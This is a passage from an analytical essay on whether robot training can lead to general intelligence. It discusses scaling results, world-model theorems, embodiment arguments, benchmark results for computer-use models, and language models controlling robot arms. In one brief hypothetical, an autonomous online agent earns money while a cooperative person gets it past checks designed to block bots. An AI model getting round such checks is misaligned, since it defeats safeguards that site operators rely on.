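Robots can also gain abilities that no curve predicted. Among 275 experiments on data, Sartor and Thompson counted 18 in which a robot went from no success at the smallest scale to some success at a larger one. GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration may be another example. Generalist did not train the model for this and says the result was a surprise, although the company had been tracking prediction error for months. The error was still falling after more than eight months, but the developers changed the model's design and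 algorithms during that time, so the curve reflects the progress of the whole research programme and not the effect of data alone.

People who expect scaling to produce general competence can fairly cite such surprises, which make further ones more plausible. But we can't use them to predict which abilities will appear or how much data each will take.

### Can a general-purpose robot be pretrained?

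In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, an essay based on a May 2026 talk in Edmonton, Jun Jin (writing as jimchris) argues that the scaling approach has the wrong goal. He accepts that average scores improve with more data, larger models and more computation. He distinguishes this from the stronger claim that scale reliably brings large improvements in conditions unlike those in training. He thinks the evidence for the stronger claim is good in language, less settled in computer vision and weaker still in robotics.

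Jin begins with a difference in interface. A language model always receives and produces text, however unfamiliar the topic, whereas a new handle, a worn tool or a slippery floor changes what a robot's actions do. He combines this with Javed and Sutton's Big World Hypothesis, which holds that the world is far larger than any agent in it. No dataset could cover every situation, so a robot has to keep learning after it leaves the factory. He argues that the aim should be to increase useful experience, because one failure, followed by a person's correction and a recovery, may teach a robot far more than ten thousand easy successes.

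Jin doubts that reinforcement learning after pretraining can provide this experience for open-ended work, though he agrees that it helps with a known task in a controlled setting. He cites the familiar problems of scoring, costly failures and negative transfer, and adds that a deployed robot gets no signal that its task has changed. If every new object or preference needs another round of training, the method produces a collection of local fixes.

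Jin's thesis is narrower than his title suggests. He means that nobody can specify general competence once and for all before a robot is deployed, but he still wants robots to start from pretrained models. His argument therefore counts against reaching claim 3 with a single model that never changes, but it doesn't rule out reaching it with a robot that learns quickly on the job. The forum commenter's shared components, which learn from every robot that uses them, are closer to what Jin wants than to the fixed model he rejects.

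Luo Jianlan, chief scientist of the robot maker Agibot and a former student of Levine's, makes a related argument in an interview published in English as *Robotics will not get its “GPT moment” by following LLMs* (Cheng). He says that error during pretraining is a fairly stable guide to what a language model can do, whereas a robot model's error on recordings may fall without any improvement in real workplaces. He adds that companies count data differently, since a "data point" may be a video, a simulated attempt or one of many repetitions of the same task.

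Luo proposes a different test. Suppose a company installs robots in convenience stores and needs a great deal of new data for each of the first 20. If the hundredth store needs almost none, the robots are becoming general in a way that matters. Luo does not claim to know how much data this would take. Robots might need data from most of the world's homes before they could work in the rest, or data from 10,000 homes might be enough, and he says nobody can yet prove which.

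Proponents of scaling can answer much of this with their results. At both Generalist and Xiaomi, more pretraining raised success on real robots, so the falling error did correspond to better performance. GEN-1 reached 99% on its selected tasks with about an hour of robot data for each, which is hard to reconcile with Luo's view that a model trained from scratch needs real robot data at its core. Results from GEN-1.5 suggest that pretraining can itself produce a model that learns quickly. Generalist argues that, past a certain scale, adapting to a new task requires negligible resources.

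That last argument is the most direct challenge to Jin, but what GEN-1.5 learns from a demonstration doesn't last. As eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* points out, the weights stay the same, so someone has to demonstrate the task again once the recording leaves the 30-second memory. The version that updates its weights keeps what it learns, but Generalist tested it only one task at a time and has not shown that a robot could learn a hundred jobs in succession and still do the first.

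The trend seems to favour scaling by Luo's test. GEN-0's real-robot tests used 5.6 hours of data for each task, GEN-1 used about one hour, and GEN-1.5 used five minutes or a single demonstration. But the tasks became shorter and GEN-1.5's success rates were lower, so these figures aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would give all three models the same unfamiliar tasks and measure how much data each needed to reach the same success rate.

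## Whether general intelligence requires a world model or a body

Some people who favour the robot route believe it is the only one that can work. They may think that every generally intelligent machine must contain a world model, or that it must have a body. Both claims are about what general intelligence requires, but the proposal needs the robot route to be enough to produce it.

A body or a world model could be necessary for general intelligence without being nearly sufficient. A cat has a body and seems to predict the effects of its jumps very well, but this doesn't enable it to learn algebra. If a body proved necessary, systems trained without one would be ruled out, and anyone confident that AGI will arrive should expect it to come from robots or something like them. Claim 4 would still need its own evidence. If a body proved unnecessary, robots could still succeed, but so could other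 systems.

### Brooks's case against internal models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument against world models in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He rejected the usual design, in which separate units process information and pass internal descriptions to one another. His robots instead ran many simple activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and movement. They operated without supervision in ordinary offices. The blog A History of AI describes one of his machines, Genghis, a walking robot that weighed under a kilogram and moved its legs with model-aeroplane motors.

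Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. In a kitchen arm built on this principle, one layer might pull the gripper back when it meets resistance, another might close the fingers when something touches them, and a third might move the arm towards the nearest plate. None of the layers predicts anything or stores a map, so the arm has no map to correct if someone moves the dish rack.

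Brooks later remarked that critics often thought he rejected representation altogether. Passages quoted in a historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, suggest that he objected more specifically to the assumption that a machine needs an objective model of the world in which it identifies each object and tracks it over time.

A robot can see where a plate is, but not what would happen if it lifted the plate by its rim. To choose between plans, a robot seems to need some knowledge of their consequences.

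### What counts as competence in the theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and that the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, always observes the full state, and follows a fixed rule with no randomness. Several of these assumptions fail in a real kitchen. For example, an arm that has smashed a glass can't return to the state in which the glass was whole.

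A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or perform a certain action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and their number is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent is competent up to depth n if, for every goal of that depth or less,

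P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best possible agent).

The number δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how developers built or trained the agent.

### Recovering a model from choices

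The proof works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that a wet plate slips when the kitchen arm lifts it by the rim. The observer gives the arm a goal that involves ten lifts. If the arm first moves left, it succeeds only if the plate slips at most r times, and if it first moves right, only if the plate slips more than r times. The arm can't change how slippery the plate is, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely outcome.

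If the true probability of a slip is 30%, the chance of more than two slips is 62%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best possible agent therefore moves right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. The observer can infer from this switch alone that about three lifts in ten end in a slip.

A weaker agent makes the switching point less precise. With δ at 0.4, the arm could move left when r is 2 and still count as competent, since its 38% chance of success is more than 60% of the 62% maximum. More lifts make the estimate more precise, but each lift adds sub-goals, so the agent must be competent at deeper goals.

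Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ at 0.1, this gives the following limits for a common event and a rare one.

| Goal depth n | Plate slips, P = 30% | Glass shatters, P = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 101 | 6.8 points | 0.47 points |
| 1,001 | 2.2 points | 0.15 points |

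Halving the maximum error takes goals about four times as deep. For goals with about ten sub-goals, already long for today's robots, the theorem guarantees only a rough model. Even at a depth of 1,001, the maximum error in the probability that the glass shatters is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent might encode almost nothing about rare accidents. But depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds at goals of depth 1,001 only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would still have to encode the probability of slipping to within 6.5 percentage points.

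The result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To get a plug into a socket with the next push, a robot has to know which push works best, but not whether it works 70% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at immediate goals.

They also tested the method on agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound did not guarantee accurate models. But the recovered models were accurate on average, and their errors shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the formula suggests. The method can therefore work even when agents fail at some goals, at least in an environment far simpler than a real kitchen.

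### How far the recovered model reaches

Brooks's view and the theorem conflict less than they seem to. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many different goals, so a robot with a single job could still work as Brooks described. It also shows only that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent has a separate component for prediction or uses the information to plan. A vision-language-action model that makes no explicit predictions could satisfy the theorem if it were competent enough. But the result undermines the hope that a general agent could avoid learning how its actions change the world.

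*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't observe the full state. It requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about its environment.

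The extension to partial observation implies that even an agent that can't tell any states apart must know the probabilities, because the goals refer to the true state and not to what the agent observes. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. He adds that the result might fail if success also depended on speed. A working robot uses cameras to judge whether it has succeeded and has to finish on time, so it is unclear how strictly the theorem applies to it.

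The most important limit for the robot proposal is that the recovered model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An arm that can achieve any goal in a kitchen must have a model of that kitchen. The proof does not imply that it also has a model of building sites, let alone an understanding of contract law. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a small set of simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge to handle any other task. This is encouraging for claim 3, but the mathematics covers only tasks in the same environment.

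A robot arm may need more knowledge to work in a new kitchen than to achieve new goals in a familiar one. Suppose steam and hot plates always appear together when the arm opens a dishwasher. To achieve new goals in that kitchen, the arm only needs to know that they occur together. In a kitchen where a fan removes the steam, it also needs to know that clearing the steam doesn't cool the plates. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result by two of them to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

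The theorem also shows only that a competent agent must contain a model of its environment. The proposal is to build the model first in the hope of producing a competent agent, and the theorem doesn't show that this will work. An accurate model contains the information needed to choose good actions in its environment, but the agent still has to search for those actions. The theorem gives no reason to prefer robots either, because a software agent that met the same standard would also have to contain a model of its environment.

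### The case for a body

Some researchers argue that a model learned without a body will always lack something. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the embodiment thesis holds that physical limits, the energy needed to stay alive and the link between sensing and movement are part of what intelligence is. The paper cites Lakoff and Johnson's argument that human concepts reflect the structure of bodily experience. It describes the thesis as well supported in cognitive science and developmental psychology, but more contested than the claim that intelligence needs causal reasoning. The moderate version of the thesis holds that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone can't.

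The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues more directly from the weaknesses of current AI:

1. A general intelligence must be able to solve problems that arise in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.
2. Symbols can't fully represent such problems. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way.
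3. A network trained to predict the next word keeps only what helps with that prediction. If a collection of shortcuts is easier to learn than a model of the world, the network will probably learn the shortcuts.
4. Adding images and movement doesn't solve this. Developers usually train separate components for each kind of data and then join them, which cuts the deep connections between seeing, speaking and acting. The result also copies concepts that people have already formed and doesn't learn how to form new ones.
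5. Developers should therefore put interaction with the environment first and let the handling of words and images emerge from it.

Spiegel illustrates the third premise with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A person rejects it by thinking about the sizes of the two objects. A network could instead learn a special grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn so many such rules that it would appear to understand the world. Spiegel presents this explanation of language models as a conjecture.

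The first premise is mainly a matter of definition, and it matches the definition of general intelligence used here. The second is convincing for physical work, since a system without motors can't sweep a floor, but less convincing for learning, because a system might learn about floors from video or simulation and acquire a body afterwards. The third applies to more than language. In experiments by Vafa and colleagues, a network learned to predict the paths of planets without learning the law that governs them, so training on physical data doesn't prevent shortcuts.

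The fourth premise is a problem for the robot proposal. Most of the best-performing robots so far run on vision-language-action models, which developers build in much the way Spiegel criticises. If he is right, these robots may not lead to general intelligence either. His conclusion is also weaker than a claim of strict necessity, because he expects the multimodal approach to fail "in the near term" and leaves open the possibility of joining separate kinds of data more carefully.

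Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a different case against language models as a route to human-level intelligence. He argues that people and animals learn much of what they know about the world by observing it, and that text leaves out much of this knowledge. He adds that a system built only to produce the next word has no separate model for comparing the results of possible actions. He concludes that machines should learn from rich sensory data and use predictions to plan. Because a machine can't predict every detail of what it will see, he thinks it should predict abstract representations instead.

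LeCun argues that machines need a world model and sensory data, which they could have without a body. V-JEPA 2, which uses the architecture he proposed, learned mostly from internet video and needed few robot recordings. If that balance is roughly right, a robot could get most of its knowledge from observation and a small but important part from its own movements.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, answer the embodiment thesis by separating grounding from embodiment, two ideas that often go together. Grounding gives symbols meaning by linking them consistently to something outside the symbols. Embodiment is spatial presence in the physical world. A body provides grounding, but a digital environment with consistent rules could too.

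They define intelligence as having four abilities and argue that none of them requires a body:

- Motivation requires an agent to rank some states above others. Feedback from any environment outside the agent can provide the ranking.
- Prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistical structure.
- An understanding of causes comes from acting and observing what changes, which a program can do with files and websites.
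- Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve them. Programs have done this in chess and Go.

One proposed example of general intelligence without a body is an agent that operates online and must earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It writes software, sells its work, compares the returns and expands whatever earns the most. A cooperative person gets it past checks designed to block bots and transfers money when asked, but contributes no ideas. A defender of embodiment could reply that the agent is borrowing that person's body, but clicking a box on request adds very little physical knowledge.

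Much of the disagreement is about definitions, as Ma and Narayanan accept. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. Someone who counts plumbing and cooking as part of general intelligence can't make that reply. Their examples also show only that programs can have each ability in some setting, not that one program can have all four across most kinds of problems.

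Ma and Narayanan also say that artificial intelligence will probably arise first through embodiment, because it is hard to build a digital world that is rich and consistent enough. Their argument is therefore compatible with pursuing general intelligence through robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, an older reply to Brooks, was more optimistic about software. It proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, partly because experiments there need less money, effort and expertise. It called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research, which is a claim about how to do research, not about what minds require.

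### China's support for embodied AI

*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the Chinese government's large-scale support for research on embodiment. It contrasts China with the United States and Europe, where many leading researchers and companies regard language models and their multimodal versions as the most promising path to AGI.

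In May 2023, Beijing's city government listed embodied intelligence among its "new paths" for general AI. In October 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied intelligence in stages, ending with AGI. The premier's annual work report included embodied intelligence for the first time in March 2025. A Beijing plan for 2025–2027 calls for about 10,000 embodied robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion).

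Several Chinese scientists quoted in the report come close to saying that general intelligence requires a body. Lu Cewu and Wang He describe the lack of physical interaction in large models as a bottleneck on the path to AGI. Tan Tieniu has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably. Others see bodies as an addition to language models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, for example, says a language model can serve as a robot's brain, and Huang Tiejun counts embodied models as one of three paths to AGI.

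These statements are evidence of what influential people expect and where money will go, but they aren't experimental results. A government could also support robots for their industrial value, whatever it thought about AGI. Hannas and colleagues list several advantages of embodied AI that they describe as theoretical, including fewer false statements, a nearly unlimited supply of data and the ability to share what each machine learns. The last closely resembles the shared components in the forum proposal.

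The Chinese use of "embodiment" also covers virtual systems as well as physical ones. CSET's examples include a large social simulator in Wuhan intended to help achieve AGI. If any agent that acts in an environment and observes the results counts as embodied, the claim that AGI requires embodiment is much easier to accept, but it gives little support for robotics in particular, because Ma and Narayanan's internet agent would also qualify.

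### Evidence from models not built as robots

A single generally intelligent machine without a body would refute the claim that a body is necessary. There is no consensus that such a machine exists, but researchers can use recent models to test narrower versions of the claim. The most informative case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 for work on computers.

One test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds to each action and plan ahead. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness is the same for all developers' models and lets each model keep notes as it plays. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI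 number came from a harness, not the model* puts the comparable score for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%.

Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels with this harness. The 99.9% score is useful for judging the complete system, but the 62.7% score is fairer for comparing models.

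In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the order of its planned moves, using a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs to simulate moving guards and compared its predictions with what happened. Astra therefore sometimes builds an explicit world model while it works, as one might expect from the work of Richens and colleagues. This also weakens the fourth premise of Spiegel's argument, since Astra was forming useful concepts for games it had no instructions for.

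The other test is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions. That access can't easily explain the 87.8% that OpenAI reports for Claude Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic.

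These results are strong evidence that a system doesn't need to be a robot to do advanced mathematics or to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. They are weaker evidence about what such a system has to learn from, because OpenAI's announcement does not describe Astra's training data, which could include video, simulated physics or robot recordings. Such models also learn from text written by people with bodies, so a defender of embodiment can argue that Astra inherited some of its understanding from them. Even if so, a machine could acquire that understanding without a body of its own.

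ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out much of what makes physical work hard. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Astra would be stronger evidence that general intelligence doesn't need a body if it could also handle wet plates, worn tools and people who change their minds.

Many defenders of embodiment would insist on that kind of test. Spiegel counts physical problems as part of general intelligence, and two of the researchers quoted by Hannas and colleagues suggest that embodied AI may belong in the definition of AGI. By such a definition, a complete AGI needs some way to act on the physical world. But it could still learn most of what it knows without a body and then learn to control one, which would make robotics the last step toward general intelligence rather than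 its source.

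## The unexplained step from physical skill to other kinds of thinking

Claim 4 is that competence at physical work extends to language, mathematics, planning and science. The forum proposal starts with robots trained on checkable jobs and ends with "true AGI", with chips, shared software and revenue in between. It doesn't explain how a system that predicts objects and forces would come to prove a theorem or understand an argument.

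Suppose two networks predict equally well how plates slide, tip and break, but only one can also prove that there are infinitely many primes. Training to reduce prediction error would not favour the network that can do the proof. A defender of claim 4 has to explain why a network would acquire this ability anyway, either because it improves physical predictions or because it is a by-product of something that does.

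Training networks to predict the next word produced working computer programs, although nobody had a detailed account of how it would, and a defender could cite this as a precedent. But text contains programs, proofs and arguments, so a network can lower its error by learning how they continue, whereas joint angles and force readings contain none of these. Videos of people do include conversation and writing, but a robot that learned to argue from them would have learned from language, not from handling objects.

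The objection is that this step lacks an explanation, which doesn't show that none could exist. There are at least four candidates: abstract ideas could grow out of bodily ones, open-ended play could produce them, reward alone could be enough, or developers could combine robot training with a language model.

### Building abstract ideas from bodily ones

Lakoff and Johnson's view that human concepts reflect bodily experience suggests how physical skill might lead to mathematics. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez developed this idea in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), arguing that people understand arithmetic partly through collecting objects and moving along a path, and understand sets through their experience of containers.

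The kitchen arm would have plenty of experience with containers. If a fork is in the basket and the basket is in the dishwasher, the fork is in the dishwasher. The same pattern becomes a logical inference when categories replace containers. For example, all squares are rectangles and all rectangles are polygons, so all squares are polygons.

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the way people talk, as when they say prices rise or an argument collapses. Laboratory evidence is less secure. In one well-known experiment, people responded faster to a sentence such as "open the drawer" when they had to respond by moving their hand in the direction the sentence implied. Morey and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in many laboratories and didn't find the effect. Even if the effect were real, it would concern how adults process sentences, not how they first learned to reason.

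The account also doesn't explain how a learner gets from containers to categories. A network could learn that forks stay inside baskets without representing "inside" in a form it could apply to squares. Similarly, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary motion predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable law of gravity.

A robot also could not discover all of mathematics by handling objects. A square tile with one-metre sides has a diagonal of √2 metres, and no fraction equals √2. A robot could never learn this by measuring tiles, because some fraction always matches a measurement to within its margin of error. People prove it by assuming that some fraction equals √2 and deriving a contradiction. Experience with tiles may help a learner understand what length is, but the ability to reason by contradiction has to come from somewhere else.

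### Open-ended play in simulated worlds

In the sixth step of the forum proposal, robots design other robots for unexplored environments, using techniques similar to those in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study. In that study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues put two teams of simulated agents in a space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders scored a point at each time step if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. Seekers scored the reverse. Agents could move objects and lock them in place but earned no points directly for doing so.

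Over hundreds of millions of games, each team's progress created a new problem for the other. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the search began. The seekers then learned to stand on a box and move it across the floor, which the simulator's physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking every box.

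These strategies are impressive because nobody programmed them, but the transfer tests are more relevant to claim 4. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents that had first learned to explore for its own sake. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better at three tasks: finding and locking a box and then returning to where they started, locking boxes in a particular order, and moving boxes to marked positions. They were slower to learn to build a shelter around an object, but eventually did it as well as the other agents.

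They did slightly worse on the remaining task, keeping count of objects that moved out of sight. This was probably the closest of the five to abstract thinking. The researchers suggested that the agents' skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt. If so, the agents had learned to use boxes and ramps over hundreds of millions of games without developing separate abilities, such as counting, that they could apply elsewhere.

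Later projects used far more varied play. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents on hundreds of thousands of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The agents could make progress in many games they had never played, including versions of hide-and-seek. This supports the idea, required by claim 3, that varied play produces broad skill. But each goal was a combination of simple physical relations, such as holding one object or standing near another, so the tests could not show whether the agents had learned anything about mathematics or language.

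Google DeepMind's more recent agent plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the developers trained it first on recordings of human players, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results could be checked automatically. The agent follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training used only English. It also chops down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji.

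The developers attribute these abilities to Gemini, the language model on which they built the agent. The previous version, SIMA 1, learned language from scratch during gameplay training and was limited to the vocabulary used to annotate the games. SIMA 2's wider understanding of language came from Gemini, which had learned it before gameplay training began. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in the training games, though changes in data and training methods may account for part of the gain.

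### Whether reward alone is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose a more general process in *Reward Is Enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward in an environment. In a rich environment, even a simple goal may call for many abilities. In one of their examples, a robot that tries to keep a kitchen clean would need to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they go and control its movements. It could do better by predicting mess from what people say and by encouraging children to make less.

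This may answer the objection, because it gives the robot a use for language. DeepMind's AlphaZero provides some support, since it developed sophisticated strategies in chess, shogi and Go from the results of games against itself. However, it used a separately trained network for each game, and none of them learned to do anything outside its game.

An ability can be useful and still be extremely hard to find by trial and error. Suppose the kitchen robot knows 1,000 words but not what they mean, and one particular three-word request would persuade a child to carry a plate to the sink. If the robot picks three words at random, it has a one in a billion chance of making that request. At one attempt per second, it would need about 32 years on average. A teacher could reward partial success, but would then supply some of the knowledge the robot was supposed to discover. Silver and colleagues offer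 no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

The argument in *Reward Is Enough* also fits poorly with the forum proposal's focus on jobs that are easy to score. It relies on environments where success requires many different abilities. A robot that gets one point when every plate is in its slot doesn't need to hold a conversation or learn number theory. If developers add customers, colleagues and long projects so that the robot does need these abilities, success becomes much harder to check. Mastering narrow, checkable jobs therefore wouldn't force a robot to learn to reason, as a rich enough goal might.

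### Joining robot training to a language model

The remaining candidate already works in a limited sense. A vision-language-action model can combine physical skill with language, so this approach doesn't require an explanation of how language could emerge from forces and images.

But this avoids the step that claim 4 describes, because the language came before the physical training. A robot could also help a language model do science by running experiments for it, without improving the model's reasoning.

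Claim 4 holds only if learning to control a robot improves a system's general reasoning. Researchers have studied transfer in the opposite direction much more, where general knowledge and reasoning may help a system control a robot.

### What general models can do with a robot

At Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models on simulated control problems, legged robots and a robot arm. They used four main control interfaces:

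- In direct control, the model chose each low-level action, such as the forces on a robot's joints or the next movement of a gripper.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that turned sensor readings into actions.
- In policy control, it gave instructions to a separate network that had already learned to move the robot.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, it designed the rewards and training for a new policy, then used the result.

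The composite score averaged normalised results across every robot and task except high-level walking and navigation. It ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Newer models generally did better, but the interface mattered about as much as the model.

For direct manipulation, each model controlled a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, it received camera images and force readings and output seven numbers to control the next movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview again did best, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts. The newer models often reached or touched the right object before they failed.

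Poor spatial awareness explains some of these failures. In a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when the researchers gave it a cursor that it could place on the gripper camera's image to identify an object and its distance. Extra reasoning made no major difference to the Claude models' direct manipulation.

Legged robots were harder because a model had to correct the robot's balance continuously. No model ever stood the simulated humanoid up from a collapsed position. Several models kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds with Python controllers. The simulator paused while a model chose each direct action, so the test didn't penalise models for being slow. The researchers estimated that real-time control would require responses roughly a hundred times faster.

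Berman and colleagues also had the language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that could already control the arm. At each step, the language model could accept, change or replace MolmoAct's proposed movement. Every language model did much better this way than when it controlled the arm directly, but all of them did worse than MolmoAct alone on tasks familiar to MolmoAct. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it changed or replaced MolmoAct's movements too often.

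The result changed on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some success, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the differences between them are uncertain. Still, the combined system's success suggests that general knowledge can help a robot adapt its existing skills.

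A newer experiment found a larger benefit from reasoning. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested models on 50 simulated tasks without first training them in that simulator. General vision-language models from the Qwen family succeeded 3.2–4.0% of the time when they answered immediately and 8.2–10.8% when they reasoned first. Four vision-language-action models, all trained on robot data, succeeded 1.4–10.8% of the time. Such models usually need some training on the robot they will control, so the comparison put them at a disadvantage.

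Guo and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on more than 5,300 hours of robot recordings mixed with general questions about images. The model wrote its movements as short text commands, such as "move five centimetres along an axis". Its success rate was 17.8%, compared with 8.2% for the original model when it reasoned first. The model therefore learned something from the robot data that it had not learned from its general training, at least about controlling robots.

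The paper was partly a response to GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots in manipulation tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. OpenAI hasn't described Astra's training data, so the source of this ability is unclear.

None of these experiments tests claim 4 directly, but they show that a system can be far better at intellectual work than at putting a plate on a stove. Such a large gap would be surprising if the two relied on mostly the same abilities. A robot that mastered putting plates on stoves might therefore improve little at intellectual work, although transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other.

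### How much breadth comes from language pretraining

Robots built on language models can often respond to words and objects that never appeared in their robot training. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, tested where this ability comes from. They trained a model, VLM2VLA, on robot recordings with the movements written as ordinary text. In one test, the robot had to pick up whichever object was above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon*. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts, although the robot recordings contained nothing about the character. It also often responded correctly when asked in Hindi to pick up a carrot.

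The robot data taught VLM2VLA how to pick things up, and its earlier training on text and images let it identify Ash Ketchum and understand Hindi. But a model can have this knowledge and fail to act on it. The researchers trained another version that wrote movement commands with rarely used symbols instead of digits. This version did about as well as VLM2VLA on general questions but succeeded in only 30% of attempts at the Ash Ketchum task.

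Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found further evidence that web data broadens what a robot can do. They asked a mobile robot to put unfamiliar objects in a drawer and measured how often it chose the right one. Continued training on images and text from the web was particularly important for choosing correctly.

But language pretraining wasn't enough. When the researchers froze the vision-language network and trained only a new component for movement, the robot scored 0% on some tasks. The original network evidently lacked information the robot needed, so physical training did teach it something new. It is harder to show, as claim 4 requires, that what it learned is useful for anything other than physical work.

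### What robot training does to general abilities

Robot training can badly damage a model's ability to answer questions. Hancock and colleagues tested several models before and after training on robot data. OpenVLA started from the Prismatic network, and VLM2VLA started from the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA, after robot training | Gemma 3 | VLM2VLA, after robot training |
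|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| Science diagrams (AI2D) | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 16.7 | 0 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| Text in images (OCRBench) | 32.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 63.9 |
| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 43.3 |

OpenVLA's score of zero on the questions about science diagrams suggests that it had stopped producing usable answers, since the questions are multiple-choice and random guessing would get some of them right. The model may have kept some of its knowledge but lost the ability to use it in replies.

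VLM2VLA lost much less because its training changed the original network only slightly. The method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each large table of weights W as it was and adds a correction,

W′ = W + BA,

where A and B are much narrower tables. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, and the narrow dimension of A and B is 16, training adjusts 128,000 numbers and leaves the original 16 million unchanged. This limits how far the model can drift from what it knew.

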